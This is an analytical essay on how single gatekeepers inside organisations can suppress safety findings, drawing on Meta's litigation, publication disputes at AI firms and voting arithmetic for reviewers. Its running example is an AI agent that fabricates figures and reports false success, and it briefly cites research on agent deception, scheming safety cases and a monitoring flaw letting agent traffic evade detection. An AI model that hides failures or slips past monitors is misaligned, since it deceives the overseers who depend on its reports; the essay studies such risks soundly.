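# Who controls safety findings inside an organisation: single gatekeepers, suppressed disagreement and the safeguards against it

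## What single-point control over safety findings means

An organisation that builds or oversees a dangerous technology usually produces most of the evidence about its dangers. A safety finding is any piece of that evidence, such as a test result, an incident report, or a reasoned judgement about whether a system may cause harm, including an unproven warning. A finding often needs the consent of a person or office, called a gatekeeper, before it can reach colleagues, a board of directors, a regulator or the public. Single-point control exists where one gatekeeper can stop a finding and no authorised route bypasses that gatekeeper. Spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine have all faced this problem. It now matters for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because they test their own products and outsiders can repeat only some of the tests.

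### Seven steps of a finding

Suppose a company has built an AI agent and plans to sell it to accountants in six weeks. The agent is a language model that uses files and software tools to carry out tasks on its own. A test suggests that the agent hides its errors. The finding passes through seven steps between the first idea and a public report.

1. Commissioning. The head of research agrees to spend two weeks of an engineer's time on whether the agent admits failure. Had she spent them on speed tests, there would be no finding to stop.
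2. Testing. The engineer sets 60 tasks that the agent cannot complete, because a file it needs is missing, and compares the agent's reports with the log of what it did. In 39 of the 60 the agent makes up figures and reports success.
3. Interpretation. The engineer concludes that the agent conceals failure. The head of research suspects that it misread an empty folder, or that the instructions pushed it to answer at any price.
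4. Drafting. Somebody writes "the agent concealed its failure in 65% of impossible tasks", or else "in artificial conditions the agent sometimes reports completion too early". A reader could defend either sentence from the log.
5. Internal circulation. The draft goes to three people, or to the whole company and the board, or it stays in a folder.
6. The decision that relies on it. Executives meet to settle whether to release the agent, with the finding in front of them or without it.
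7. Publication. The company prints the result in the documents that accompany the release, or in a later paper, or nowhere.

Researchers run tests of this kind. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), one task gave agents a file they could not open. Kimi-k2 guessed or simulated an answer 97.5% of the time instead of reporting the failure, and GPT-4.1, the least deceptive model on that task, did so 27.5% of the time. Disagreement over how to interpret results also occurs in practice. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) describes OverclaimBench, which compares reports with execution records, and MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with the beliefs testers elicit from it, to distinguish dishonesty from inaccuracy. The engineer's log provides only the first type of evidence, which shows that the reports were false but not why.

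An organisation can misinterpret the results of sound tests. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which held that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in it, judged by the rigour needed for a deployment decision. The paper attributes the gaps to the state of the field and does not single out the company.

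Control over the seven steps involves two different powers. Evaluation authority is the power to decide what people test, how they test it, and what conclusion the evidence supports. Whoever holds it controls commissioning, testing and interpretation. Dissemination authority is the power to decide who receives a finding, and it applies to internal circulation and publication. Drafting falls under both, because the wording fixes the conclusion and limits what later readers can learn.

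One person can hold all the power to interpret findings while many people share the power to circulate them, or the other way round. If the head of research alone decides what the 39 false reports mean, but every report goes to all staff, the whole company reads that the agent "sometimes reports completion too early". Colleagues can object only if the logs come with the report, so wide circulation alone does little to correct that wording. If instead any team may test and draw its own conclusions, but one office decides who reads them, the blunt version is written in full but nobody reads it, and the freedom to test does little to change that.

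### Publishing a finding and deploying a system

Neither power includes the deployment decision, which is made at the release meeting and settles whether to put a system into use. That decision is separate from the decision to publish findings about the system. The company could release the agent and print the 65% in its documentation, so that accountants know to check the work. It could hold the agent back and either publish the finding or keep quiet. Customers carry a risk they have no means of knowing about only if the company releases the agent and keeps quiet.

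So having the final word over release does not by itself give one person single-point control over findings. If a chief executive releases the agent despite a safety finding, the board and staff can contest that decision as long as they have read the finding. A mistaken release is also often easier to undo than a mistaken publication, because a company can withdraw a system that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a published recipe for misusing one. Deployment may also come long before any announcement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally, for safety-critical tasks and for AI research itself.

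Whoever judges the evidence can steer the deployment decision without having the right to make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior learns the facts with probability E and her subordinate learns them with probability e. If the superior knows the facts, she picks what she prefers. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his proposal, because choosing without the facts could turn out worse. This is rational for her as long as their interests overlap to some degree. The subordinate's preference therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If a chief executive learns the facts about one test in five and a head of research learns them about nine in ten, the head of research effectively makes 72% of the decisions,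 even though the chief executive has formal authority over all of them.

Aghion and Tirole's model understates the risk in a product launch because it assumes that no project goes ahead if neither party learns anything. A company with a launch date six weeks away would more likely launch by default. A head of research who wants the launch can therefore get it without arguing for it, as long as the safety finding never reaches the person who decides.

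### Three tests

Whether an arrangement amounts to single-point control depends on the answers to three questions.

- Can one person or office stop the finding?
- Is there a bypass, meaning an authorised route by which the finding can reach a decision-maker or the public without the gatekeeper's consent?
- Would anyone else learn that the gatekeeper had stopped it?

An organisation has single-point control over a safety finding if one office can stop the finding and there is no bypass. A bypass works only if the people entitled to use it know that the finding exists. A board with the right to demand any test result cannot use that right to get round the head of research if it has never heard of the result. A leak does not count as a bypass, because nobody authorised it.

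In its simplest form, single-point control means that one person can keep a safety finding from leaving their team. An example is a laboratory where the head of research approves every test plan and report, and staff can't send results to anyone without her signature. If she doesn't sign, nobody outside her team hears of the finding.

A more cautious company hands the job to a committee of five, which votes. No member can stop a finding alone, so the arrangement looks safe. But all five report to the vice-president for product, who appoints them, sets their pay and can reverse any vote. He can stop the finding and there is no bypass, so this too is single-point control. The five would at least know what had happened, though they would have nobody whom they were allowed to tell. With fixed terms, and a rule that he may not reverse them, the answer could change. (How many reviewers an organisation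 ought to have is a separate problem, because each added veto also adds a way to stop a finding.)

Suppose a single safety officer can refuse any report on her own, but each refusal automatically goes to the board with the full finding attached, and ten days of silence count as a refusal. This is not single-point control, because she cannot keep a finding from the board by refusing the report, even though her authority looks more concentrated on an organisation chart than the committee's. However, the rule only protects findings that somebody has written down honestly. If she approves a softened draft, there is no refusal to refer, and the board receives only the softened version.

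In the last arrangement, any team may run tests and post the results in a register open to all research staff and the board, but the policy office alone decides what leaves the company. The office therefore has single-point control over what reaches the public, though not over what reaches the board, and outsiders would probably never learn that it had refused to release a finding. The answers to the three questions depend on whom the finding was meant to reach.

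### What it is not

An organisation has single-point control over safety findings when one person decides what happens to them. This differs from secrecy, which concerns who is kept from knowing. A company that withholds a working method for defeating a model's safeguards is being secretive, but it has no single point of control if six people in separate departments agreed to the decision and the board read the details. Another company may publish fifty papers a year and still have single-point control because one person picks them all. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former laboratory staff, gives respectable reasons for keeping work internal: publication might help attackers, speed up rivals' capabilities, raise a false alarm or take too long to prepare. It also gives self-interested reasons, such as that an unsolved problem looks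 bad, or that people may ask why the laboratory does not use a costly remedy it has published. Its author is confident that the leading laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. Outsiders are usually in this position, because an unpublished result looks the same to them whatever the reason. This is a good argument for testing an organisation's structure before its motives, since people can check the structure but mostly have no way to check the motives.

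Central coordination is harmless in itself. Somebody has to schedule the tests, keep the formats consistent and stop two teams from doing the same work. An office is a gatekeeper rather than a coordinator, whatever its name, if a finding would miss its usual date for reaching the board because the office did nothing for a month.

Peer review more closely resembles single-point control. An ordinary reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from the data, and an author whose paper is refused can repair the analysis or submit it elsewhere. Review becomes single-point control when a finding cannot be released without that reviewer's approval. "Not yet convincing" is a legitimate scientific verdict, but it is also the easiest objection to raise against an unwelcome result. Suppression means preventing, altering, delaying or hiding a finding because its conclusion is unwelcome, rather than because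 it is wrong or dangerous to publish, and it can be much less visible than a ban. Single-point control makes suppression possible but does not prove it, because a gatekeeper may approve every finding submitted.

### Why the developer holds the evidence

A gatekeeper inside a company matters more because people outside often cannot produce the same finding. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that one side typically has far better access to the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Litigation differs from safety research, but an outside researcher needs much the same materials. The side that holds the evidence can also demand a justification for access that the other side could give only after seeing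 the evidence. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which makes independent replication unaffordable. Testing a finished model is far cheaper, so cost most limits research into how training produced a behaviour. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything on sale.

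Finding a safety flaw can also depend on knowing the company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. It judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

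Developers have honest reasons for confidentiality. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) lists leaks of intellectual property and security information, and the staff time needed to guard against them. But a rule that protects trade secrets will also cover embarrassing test results, and the paper acknowledges that developers may fear outside evaluators because they could find improprieties.

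The developer has only partial control over the evidence. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can substitute for another, so enough computing power, permission to query the model and a set of user logs may reveal about as much as looking inside it. Once the accounting agent is on sale, anyone can give it 60 impossible tasks. The developer has the most control over systems that never leave the company and, for other systems, before release, when the finding could still change the deployment decision.

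One executive can end up controlling a product, its safety tests and its launch announcement without anyone planning it. The engineers who built the agent know best how to test it, so testing starts in their team. Testing and development compete for the same computers and people, so the same budget-holder decides on both. The launch announcement has to cover safety, and the material for that comes from those tests and is due the same day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the outcome a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early so that the company can keep its release dates. Companies fit this description to varying degrees.

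The same pattern appears in small firms. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Managing a decision means initiating and implementing it, and controlling it means ratifying and monitoring it. The two are separate when no individual has exclusive rights to both. Fama and Jensen argue that combining them can be efficient where a few people hold the relevant knowledge, provided those people also own the business and so bear the financial effects of their decisions. An AI product team may well meet the condition about knowledge, but where safety is concerned it does not meet the one about consequences, because many of the possible harms fall on third parties (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In the invented case, those third parties are the accountants' clients, who would be harmed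 by the made-up figures and have no say at any of the seven steps.

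## How a finding can be suppressed without being banned

A gatekeeper can stop a safety finding without banning it. A ban is clumsier than other methods because the order has to be written down or given to someone who may repeat it later. A finding can be stopped more quietly at the steps between an idea and a public report, and most of the ways to do this look like things a competent manager routinely does for good reasons.

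In the invented company described earlier, the accounting agent made up figures in 39 of 60 impossible tasks. If the head of research wanted to keep that finding from the release meeting, she would have at least eight ways to do it.

| Form | What happens to the test | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| The study never starts | She gives the engineer's two weeks to speed tests | A rejected proposal, if the engineer wrote one |
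| The scope narrows | She approves the test but drops the tasks with missing files | The first test plan, beside the final one |
| The data disappear | She tells the engineer to keep no logs, or to delete them | A gap in the records, and the engineer's memory |
| The conclusion softens | "Concealed its failure in 65% of impossible tasks" becomes "sometimes reports completion too early" | Earlier drafts, where the software keeps them |
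| Lawyers join the work | A company lawyer comments on each draft, and the company calls the comments confidential | In a lawsuit, an entry in a list of withheld documents |
| Circulation shrinks | Three people get the report | The access list, which nobody left off it has seen |
| Publication slips | She asks for one more check, then another, until after the release | Submission dates and review comments |
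| Staff stop asking | She does nothing, because the engineer remembers last time | No document at all |

The methods in the middle rows are the easiest to trace. Anyone who can compare two drafts can see that a conclusion changed, and often who changed it, but a study that nobody proposed leaves no drafts to compare. The last row also contributes to the first. An engineer who has seen two proposals rejected may not write a third, so the number of refusals can fall as suppression becomes more complete. Nobody can tell from a low number of rejected safety studies whether a company has a generous research office or a frightened staff.

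Everything in the table can also happen for innocent reasons. Budgets run out, privacy law requires companies to delete some data, and first drafts often claim more than the log supports.

### Meta's rules on sensitive research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells Quest virtual-reality headsets, has left an unusually full public record of disputes over these methods. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and the press internal documents that included the company's research on Instagram and teenagers. Meta then tightened its rules and told staff in an internal FAQ that its "culture of openness" now had to be balanced against the risks of research on "sensitive topics and populations". The company says it wanted projects to be accurate and their findings to inform product decisions. But Savage (2025), a former Meta researcher, writes in *Questions for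 the Record for Cayce Savage* that research leaders and a company lawyer told her the change would "protect" researchers if their work leaked, and that the legal department also spoke of mitigating risk to Meta.

*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta Following Bombshell Whistleblower* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) includes a September 2025 letter from ten senators about Meta's research rules. The senators say that a "Social Issues Protocol" required additional advance review of research on topics such as human trafficking, suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Relying on documents from six current and former employees, they say that in practice legal staff altered, blocked and shut down studies of teenage safety. Such a rule could also be used simply to put careful people in charge of sensitive research.

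Two of the six testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee that month and later answered written questions. The other witness was Jason Sattizahn, who spent more than six years at the company. His answers appear in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025). Between them, the two witnesses describe nearly every row of the table.

Savage was the only researcher in Meta's virtual-reality team who specialised in young users. She says lawyers turned down proposals to study harms to children in virtual reality, calling the subject too "sensitive" or "risky". The company was then preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, under the name Project Salsa, so she needed to talk to children of 10 to 12. Her legal counterpart took several months to identify even a possible route to permission, which she says never came. She searched public app reviews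 for accounts of harm to children instead. Another of her studies, Project Horton, on ways of checking users' ages, passed formal review, but Meta then stopped it.

Sattizahn says a Meta lawyer narrowed the scope of his research after one of his studies linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, particularly among women. The lawyer told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. Sattizahn objected that this would cripple any attempt to prevent the harm. By his account, the lawyer agreed that the instruction was ridiculous but said they had to follow it.

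The argument over deleted data concerns an interview with a mother in Germany, during which her elder son described his younger brother's use of the headset. Sattizahn says the interview yielded evidence of sexual harm to a child under 13, and that Meta erased it as "too risky". Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the episode. It said that privacy law requires a company to delete information from children under 13 if it has no verifiable parental consent. Both researchers reply that the law covers only data that are taken directly from a child or that identify one, and that the mother had consented anyway. They may be reading the law too narrowly, because European law protects personal data even when someone else provides them. The consent argument is harder for Meta to answer, because its own statement makes deletion depend on the lack of parental consent.

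Sattizahn says that after the 2021 leaks, lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published and edited its results. Both witnesses say lawyers also controlled who inside the company could read a report, and that Savage had to show her legal counterpart anything she meant to share with anyone but her manager. A Facebook researcher once gave her a thorough document on the bullying of children and asked her not to show it to anyone or say who had shared it. When colleagues share research in secret, a product manager who needs it doesn't know whom to ask.

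Meta rejects this account. Its spokesperson Dani Lever called it a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said the company had no blanket prohibition on research about children under 13. According to Meta, lawyers give advice but never edit research results, and research leaders decide which studies go ahead. Meta says those leaders dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and a check on users' birth dates. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of citing the company's internal documents selectively.

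Neither witness alleges a blanket ban, and Sattizahn says the six did many of the 180 studies. Their complaint is about limits on what researchers could ask and report, and the number of studies can't show whether those limits existed. Savage adds that a study Meta approves may never take place, as happened with Horton. According to her dates, the parental tools were already on sale when Meta approved Horton, which weakens the company's explanation for dropping it.

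Meta's statement that lawyers never edit results could be literally true even if the lawyers were in control, because a lawyer could suggest a change and leave the researcher to make it. Savage says research managers repeatedly told her team to defer to Legal. If so, a suggestion from a lawyer was effectively an order. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, research leaders held the formal authority but, if she is right, the lawyers had much of the real authority. She also says no other body at Meta had comparable power over research, which comes close to the definition of single-point control.

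Both witnesses are open critics of the company, and some of the motives they report are inferences. But their accounts agree on specific points that a court or committee can check, and the witnesses submitted sworn declarations from all six employees, along with thousands of pages of documents.

### Privilege and the four Meta documents

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent in court, if their purpose was to get legal advice. Courts accept the loss of evidence because clients who feared disclosure would not be frank, and a lawyer who doesn't know the facts can't talk a client out of breaking the law. When the client is a company, the privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it by deciding to speak. The privilege covers the legal advice but not the underlying research. If a lawyer tells a researcher to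 cut a paragraph, the instruction may stay secret, but the lawyer's review doesn't make the paragraph privileged.

A client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud loses the protection for that advice. Courts in the District of Columbia extend this exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", which could include interfering with evidence.

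Four documents from Meta have tested that exception. They are chats between researchers, from November 2022 to July 2023, about what company lawyers had told them. The District had sued Meta under its consumer protection law, and Meta handed over the chats with other evidence. When the District pointed out that the chats might contain legal advice, Meta took them back as privileged.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the four chats herself before issuing her October 2025 ruling, *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She wrote that in two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenage users' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those passages. The third chat concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental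 health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost the privilege through its poor list of withheld documents or through an executive's public denial that the company buried research. She accepted the argument that the crime-fraud exception applied, finding probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability while related lawsuits were already under way. Probable cause requires only enough grounds for a reasonable and prudent person to believe the claim, and in a footnote Williams left open whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta told Bloomberg Law, in *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".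 *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Williams refused Meta's request to reconsider, saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages.

A week after that refusal, on 12 January, a federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's order at length, but cites it under a June date. The court agreed that a lawyer's advice to a client can lose its privilege if it is to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. It found that this had not happened here, because Meta confirmed that it still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' comments. Three of the chats concerned a study called Project MYST, and in two of them the researchers had discussed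 changes to the proposal that they "ultimately" did not make. In the fourth case, lawyers had suggested edits to a set of slides, and the slides did change over time. The court let Meta keep the chats secret but ordered it to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them. It also left room to revisit the ruling if the earlier versions turned out not to exist, since the ruling depended on them.

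Project MYST went ahead. The American Bazaar quotes one of its findings, that neither parents' nor teenagers' reports of parental supervision were associated with the survey's measures of teenagers' "attentiveness or capability". Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he could recall nothing specific about the study beyond its name, although a document seemed to show that he had approved it. His poor recall shows that a study can be completed without making much impression on the person in charge of the product, but it isn't evidence of suppression.

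On 15 January, a California state court ruled that legal privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the ruling in support of Meta. Of all the rulings, it is the clearest on how far lawyers may shape research behind the privilege. The plaintiffs may still tell a jury what the research found and that Meta did not publish it, but they may not show the legal advice that may explain why.

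Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to set aside Williams's orders by a writ of mandamus, an emergency remedy for plain errors by a lower court. The appeal judges refused in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that, according to the judges, Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The orders therefore stand, but the refusal does not mean the appeal judges would have ruled as Williams did.

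The courts were answering somewhat different questions. Williams asked what the advice was for, while the two California courts asked whether evidence had been lost. The law also differs, as the federal court noted. Some jurisdictions require proof that the crime or fraud is more likely than not, which is a higher standard than probable cause. No court decided whether Meta suppressed safety findings in the sense used here. A company could archive every draft, satisfying the federal court, and still give its executives only the last and mildest one. The fourth document makes this a practical worry, because the researchers had meant those slides for executives. The plaintiffs can compare the two versions to work out whether the edits weakened the slides, but only about three years after the presentation could have influenced a decision.

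The Chamber and NetChoice defend the lawyers. They argue that a careless sentence in an internal memo can make one employee's guess look like the company's settled view, and an opponent will read it aloud in court. Lawyers therefore routinely ask staff to mark opinions as opinions and to avoid words such as "negligence". If that advice could later reach an opponent, managers might stop asking for it and censor themselves more crudely. This argument seems right about wording, but it is a much weaker defence of dropping survey questions, because dropping them removes evidence about one kind of harm without making the survey more precise.

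A later hearing may matter more to researchers than the argument over fraud. In August 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was trying a related case in California, refused to bar all of Sattizahn's testimony. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which the privilege does not protect. On that view, nobody has to prove a crime or fraud, because the comments were never privileged. She also said that even if an instruction to change a report is privileged, a witness may describe what the report contained before the change. But she promised to judge each message separately, found one exhibit protected, and doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a trial about social media. A state judge had already restricted Sattizahn's testimony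 in a similar case.

### Three disputes at AI companies

No court has examined comparable evidence from an AI developer's research office, and the public record there consists mostly of press reports and staff accounts. The oldest of the well-known disputes took place at Google in late 2020. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper she had written with colleagues on the risks of large language models, or to remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated the reply as a resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased.

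Reuters reported the same month that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics". Authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. Reuters also reported that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray Google's technology negatively. Dean said that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. The paper on language models still came out in March 2021. Its first author, Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington, outside Google's control.

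In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Competition explains most of this. But one researcher told the newspaper that the company had blocked a study of weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of looking vindictive, and another doubted that it would publish work showing its own Gemini model performing worse than rivals. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said that it gives the affected developer time to fix them first. Google DeepMind said that its updated policies preserved researchers' ability to publish.

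Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings that AI causes economic harm, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should keep discussing hard subjects but, as the firm that puts AI into the world, also has to build solutions. A spokesperson said that the team does rigorous work and studies disruption as well as benefits.

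In all three cases the company had a reason that a fair-minded person could hold, whether or not it was the real one.

### Would a welcome result have met the same objection?

One way to distinguish suppression from legitimate review is to ask whether the gatekeeper would have raised the same objection if the study had used the same method but reached a favourable conclusion.

Suppose the engineer at the invented company runs a weak study with only six impossible tasks. The agent makes up figures in four of them, and he drafts the sentence "our agent deceives its customers". The head of research sends it back, saying that six tasks are too few and that the instructions may have pushed the agent to answer. She is right on both counts. An agent that made up figures in only a quarter of such tasks would still do so in four or more out of six about 4% of the time.

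The same test could have gone the other way, with the agent admitting failure in all six tasks and the engineer drafting "our agent is honest about its failures". That evidence would be just as weak, because an agent that made up figures in 39% of such tasks would still complete six without making any up about one time in twenty. If the head of research also returned this draft and asked for 60 tasks, her first objection was ordinary review, even though it delayed an alarming conclusion. But if she passed it to the marketing department, she was using a correct objection as a pretext to suppress the first draft.

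Under this test, Dean's complaint about late submission depends on whether Google also held back late papers with favourable conclusions. Gebru's supporters inside the company said that reviewers regularly approved papers at short notice. Google DeepMind would pass if it delayed every strategic paper by six months, but fail if it were reluctant to publish comparisons only when Gemini loses. Kwon's argument is harder to defend under the test, because nobody asks researchers to attach a solution to good news, but it may still be a sincere view of what a company owes the world. At Meta, Sattizahn says that lawyers ruled out certain analyses because the results might make the products look harmful. If so, the test is hardly needed, because the lawyers objected to the conclusion itself.

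The test gives wrong answers in several situations, though. For example, a gatekeeper has a good reason to withhold a study that finds a working way to make a model help with a weapon while publishing one that finds none, because only the first contains dangerous instructions. In such a case, it matters whether she withheld only the instructions or also the fact that the safeguard failed.

Testing whether a gatekeeper holds welcome and unwelcome findings to the same standard can clear her too easily. Suppose the head of research demands results from 1,000 tasks before she will accept any conclusion. She passes the test, but the launch is six weeks away and will go ahead unless someone objects, so her standard blocks warnings without delaying the product. A missed warning may also do far more damage than a false alarm, which is a reason to let weak evidence of danger reach the release meeting,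 clearly labelled as weak, even when equally weak evidence of safety would not be worth the executives' time. A reviewer who follows that policy fails the test because she treats the two results differently, even though her policy is better.

In a harder case, Savage says lawyers told her to remove mentions of users under 13, or under 10, from her research. Each mention was evidence that young children were using the headsets, which was the unwelcome fact. The rule still looks neutral, because it would remove mentions of happy children as well as frightened ones. Applying the test properly therefore requires knowing which fact the company did not want on record, and an outsider may guess wrong.

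Even when an investigator is looking at the right fact, there is usually no otherwise identical study with a favourable result to compare. The investigator would need several comparable studies, with their drafts and review comments, to see whether reviewers objected mostly to unfavourable results. Meta's 180 approvals would help if someone could sort them by result and compare what the lawyers changed in each. That comparison would still miss the studies that researchers never proposed, because those studies have no results.

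## How many people should be able to block or publish a finding

When one gatekeeper can quietly stop a finding, adding reviewers can reduce the problem or make it worse, depending on their powers. Three people who must all sign a report will stop more findings than one person would, but they will stop fewer if any of them can release it alone.

### Two errors

A reviewer can err by blocking a sound finding, so that the people who needed it decide without it, or by letting through one that is unsound or dangerous, such as a false alarm based on six tasks, an empty reassurance, or a working recipe for misuse. In the calculations below, "sound" means that a finding should go forward and "unsound" means that it should not, whatever the reason. A reviewer can avoid either error entirely by approving everything or refusing everything, so one error rate means little without the other.

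In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out how individual members' errors combine in an organisation's decisions. They compared market and bureaucratic economies, with reviewers choosing investment projects, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that needs approval. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from each bureau in turn. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project by itself, even one that another unit has refused.

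Suppose two reviewers each pass a given finding with probability p, independently of each other. The hierarchy, which needs both to approve, passes it with probability p². The polyarchy, which needs only one, passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that the reviewers disagree. The choice of structure therefore affects only findings on which they disagree, which the hierarchy blocks and the polyarchy passes.

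When two reviewers disagree, a company may learn nothing about whether the finding is sound. If each reviewer independently passes 80% of sound findings and 20% of unsound ones, they will split over 32% of each. The company can then decide according to which error would do more harm, or ask a third person.

### Three reviewers under three rules

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If n people review a finding and at least k of them must approve it, it passes with probability

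h = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The formula adds up the chances that exactly k reviewers approve, exactly k + 1, and so on up to all n.

Suppose there are three reviewers and, as before, each approves a sound finding with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, a sound finding passes with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and an unsound one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If any one of them can release a finding, it is blocked only when all three refuse, so a sound finding passes with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and an unsound one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If a majority decides, a sound finding passes when exactly two approve (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384) or all three do (0.512), for a total probability of 0.896. The same calculation gives 0.104 for an unsound finding.

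| Rule | Chance that a sound finding passes | Chance that an unsound finding passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All three must agree | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| Any one of three may release | 0.992 | 0.488 |
| Two of three decide | 0.896 | 0.104 |

Requiring all three reviewers to sign off blocks nearly half of all sound findings, even though every reviewer is competent and honest. Letting any one reviewer release a finding blocks fewer than one sound finding in a hundred but releases almost half of the unsound ones. Of the three rules, only majority vote both blocks fewer sound findings and releases fewer unsound ones than a single reviewer would.

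Whether a majority rule is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose sound and unsound findings are equally common. Letting any one reviewer publish a finding, instead of requiring a majority, would release another 9.6 of every hundred sound findings, but also another 38.4 of every hundred unsound ones. That is worthwhile only if blocking a sound finding does more than four times as much harm as releasing an unsound one. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority is worthwhile only if releasing an unsound finding does more than four times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Between those limits, the majority rule is best. Sah and Stiglitz derive the general condition and show that the best rule requires more signatures when a larger share of proposals are bad.

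The relative harm of a false alarm and a missed warning depends on who will receive the finding. A false alarm that reaches the board may take up half an hour of the directors' time, while a sound warning that doesn't reach them could cost the accountants' clients a lot of money. The harm from the missed warning can easily be more than four times greater, in which case any one reviewer should be able to send a finding upwards. Nobody can recall a recipe for misuse once it is on a public website, so requiring several signatures before publication may be justified even though it holds back some sound findings. A company therefore probably needs different approval rules for the board and the public.

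*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher whose software picks out a molecule that might treat malaria but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, since the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems. A safety finding on its way to the board is similar, because the directors can order a better test before they act on it.

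### A veto on a launch and a veto on a warning

Spaceflight raises the same choice between errors. An agency can launch when it should stop, or stop when it could safely launch. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Martin Landau's theory of redundancy in public administration to cover both errors, and applied it to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Heimann argued that, given what NASA knew, wrongly stopping the launch was the better error to risk. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, which can approve a harmful drug or keep a useful one from patients.

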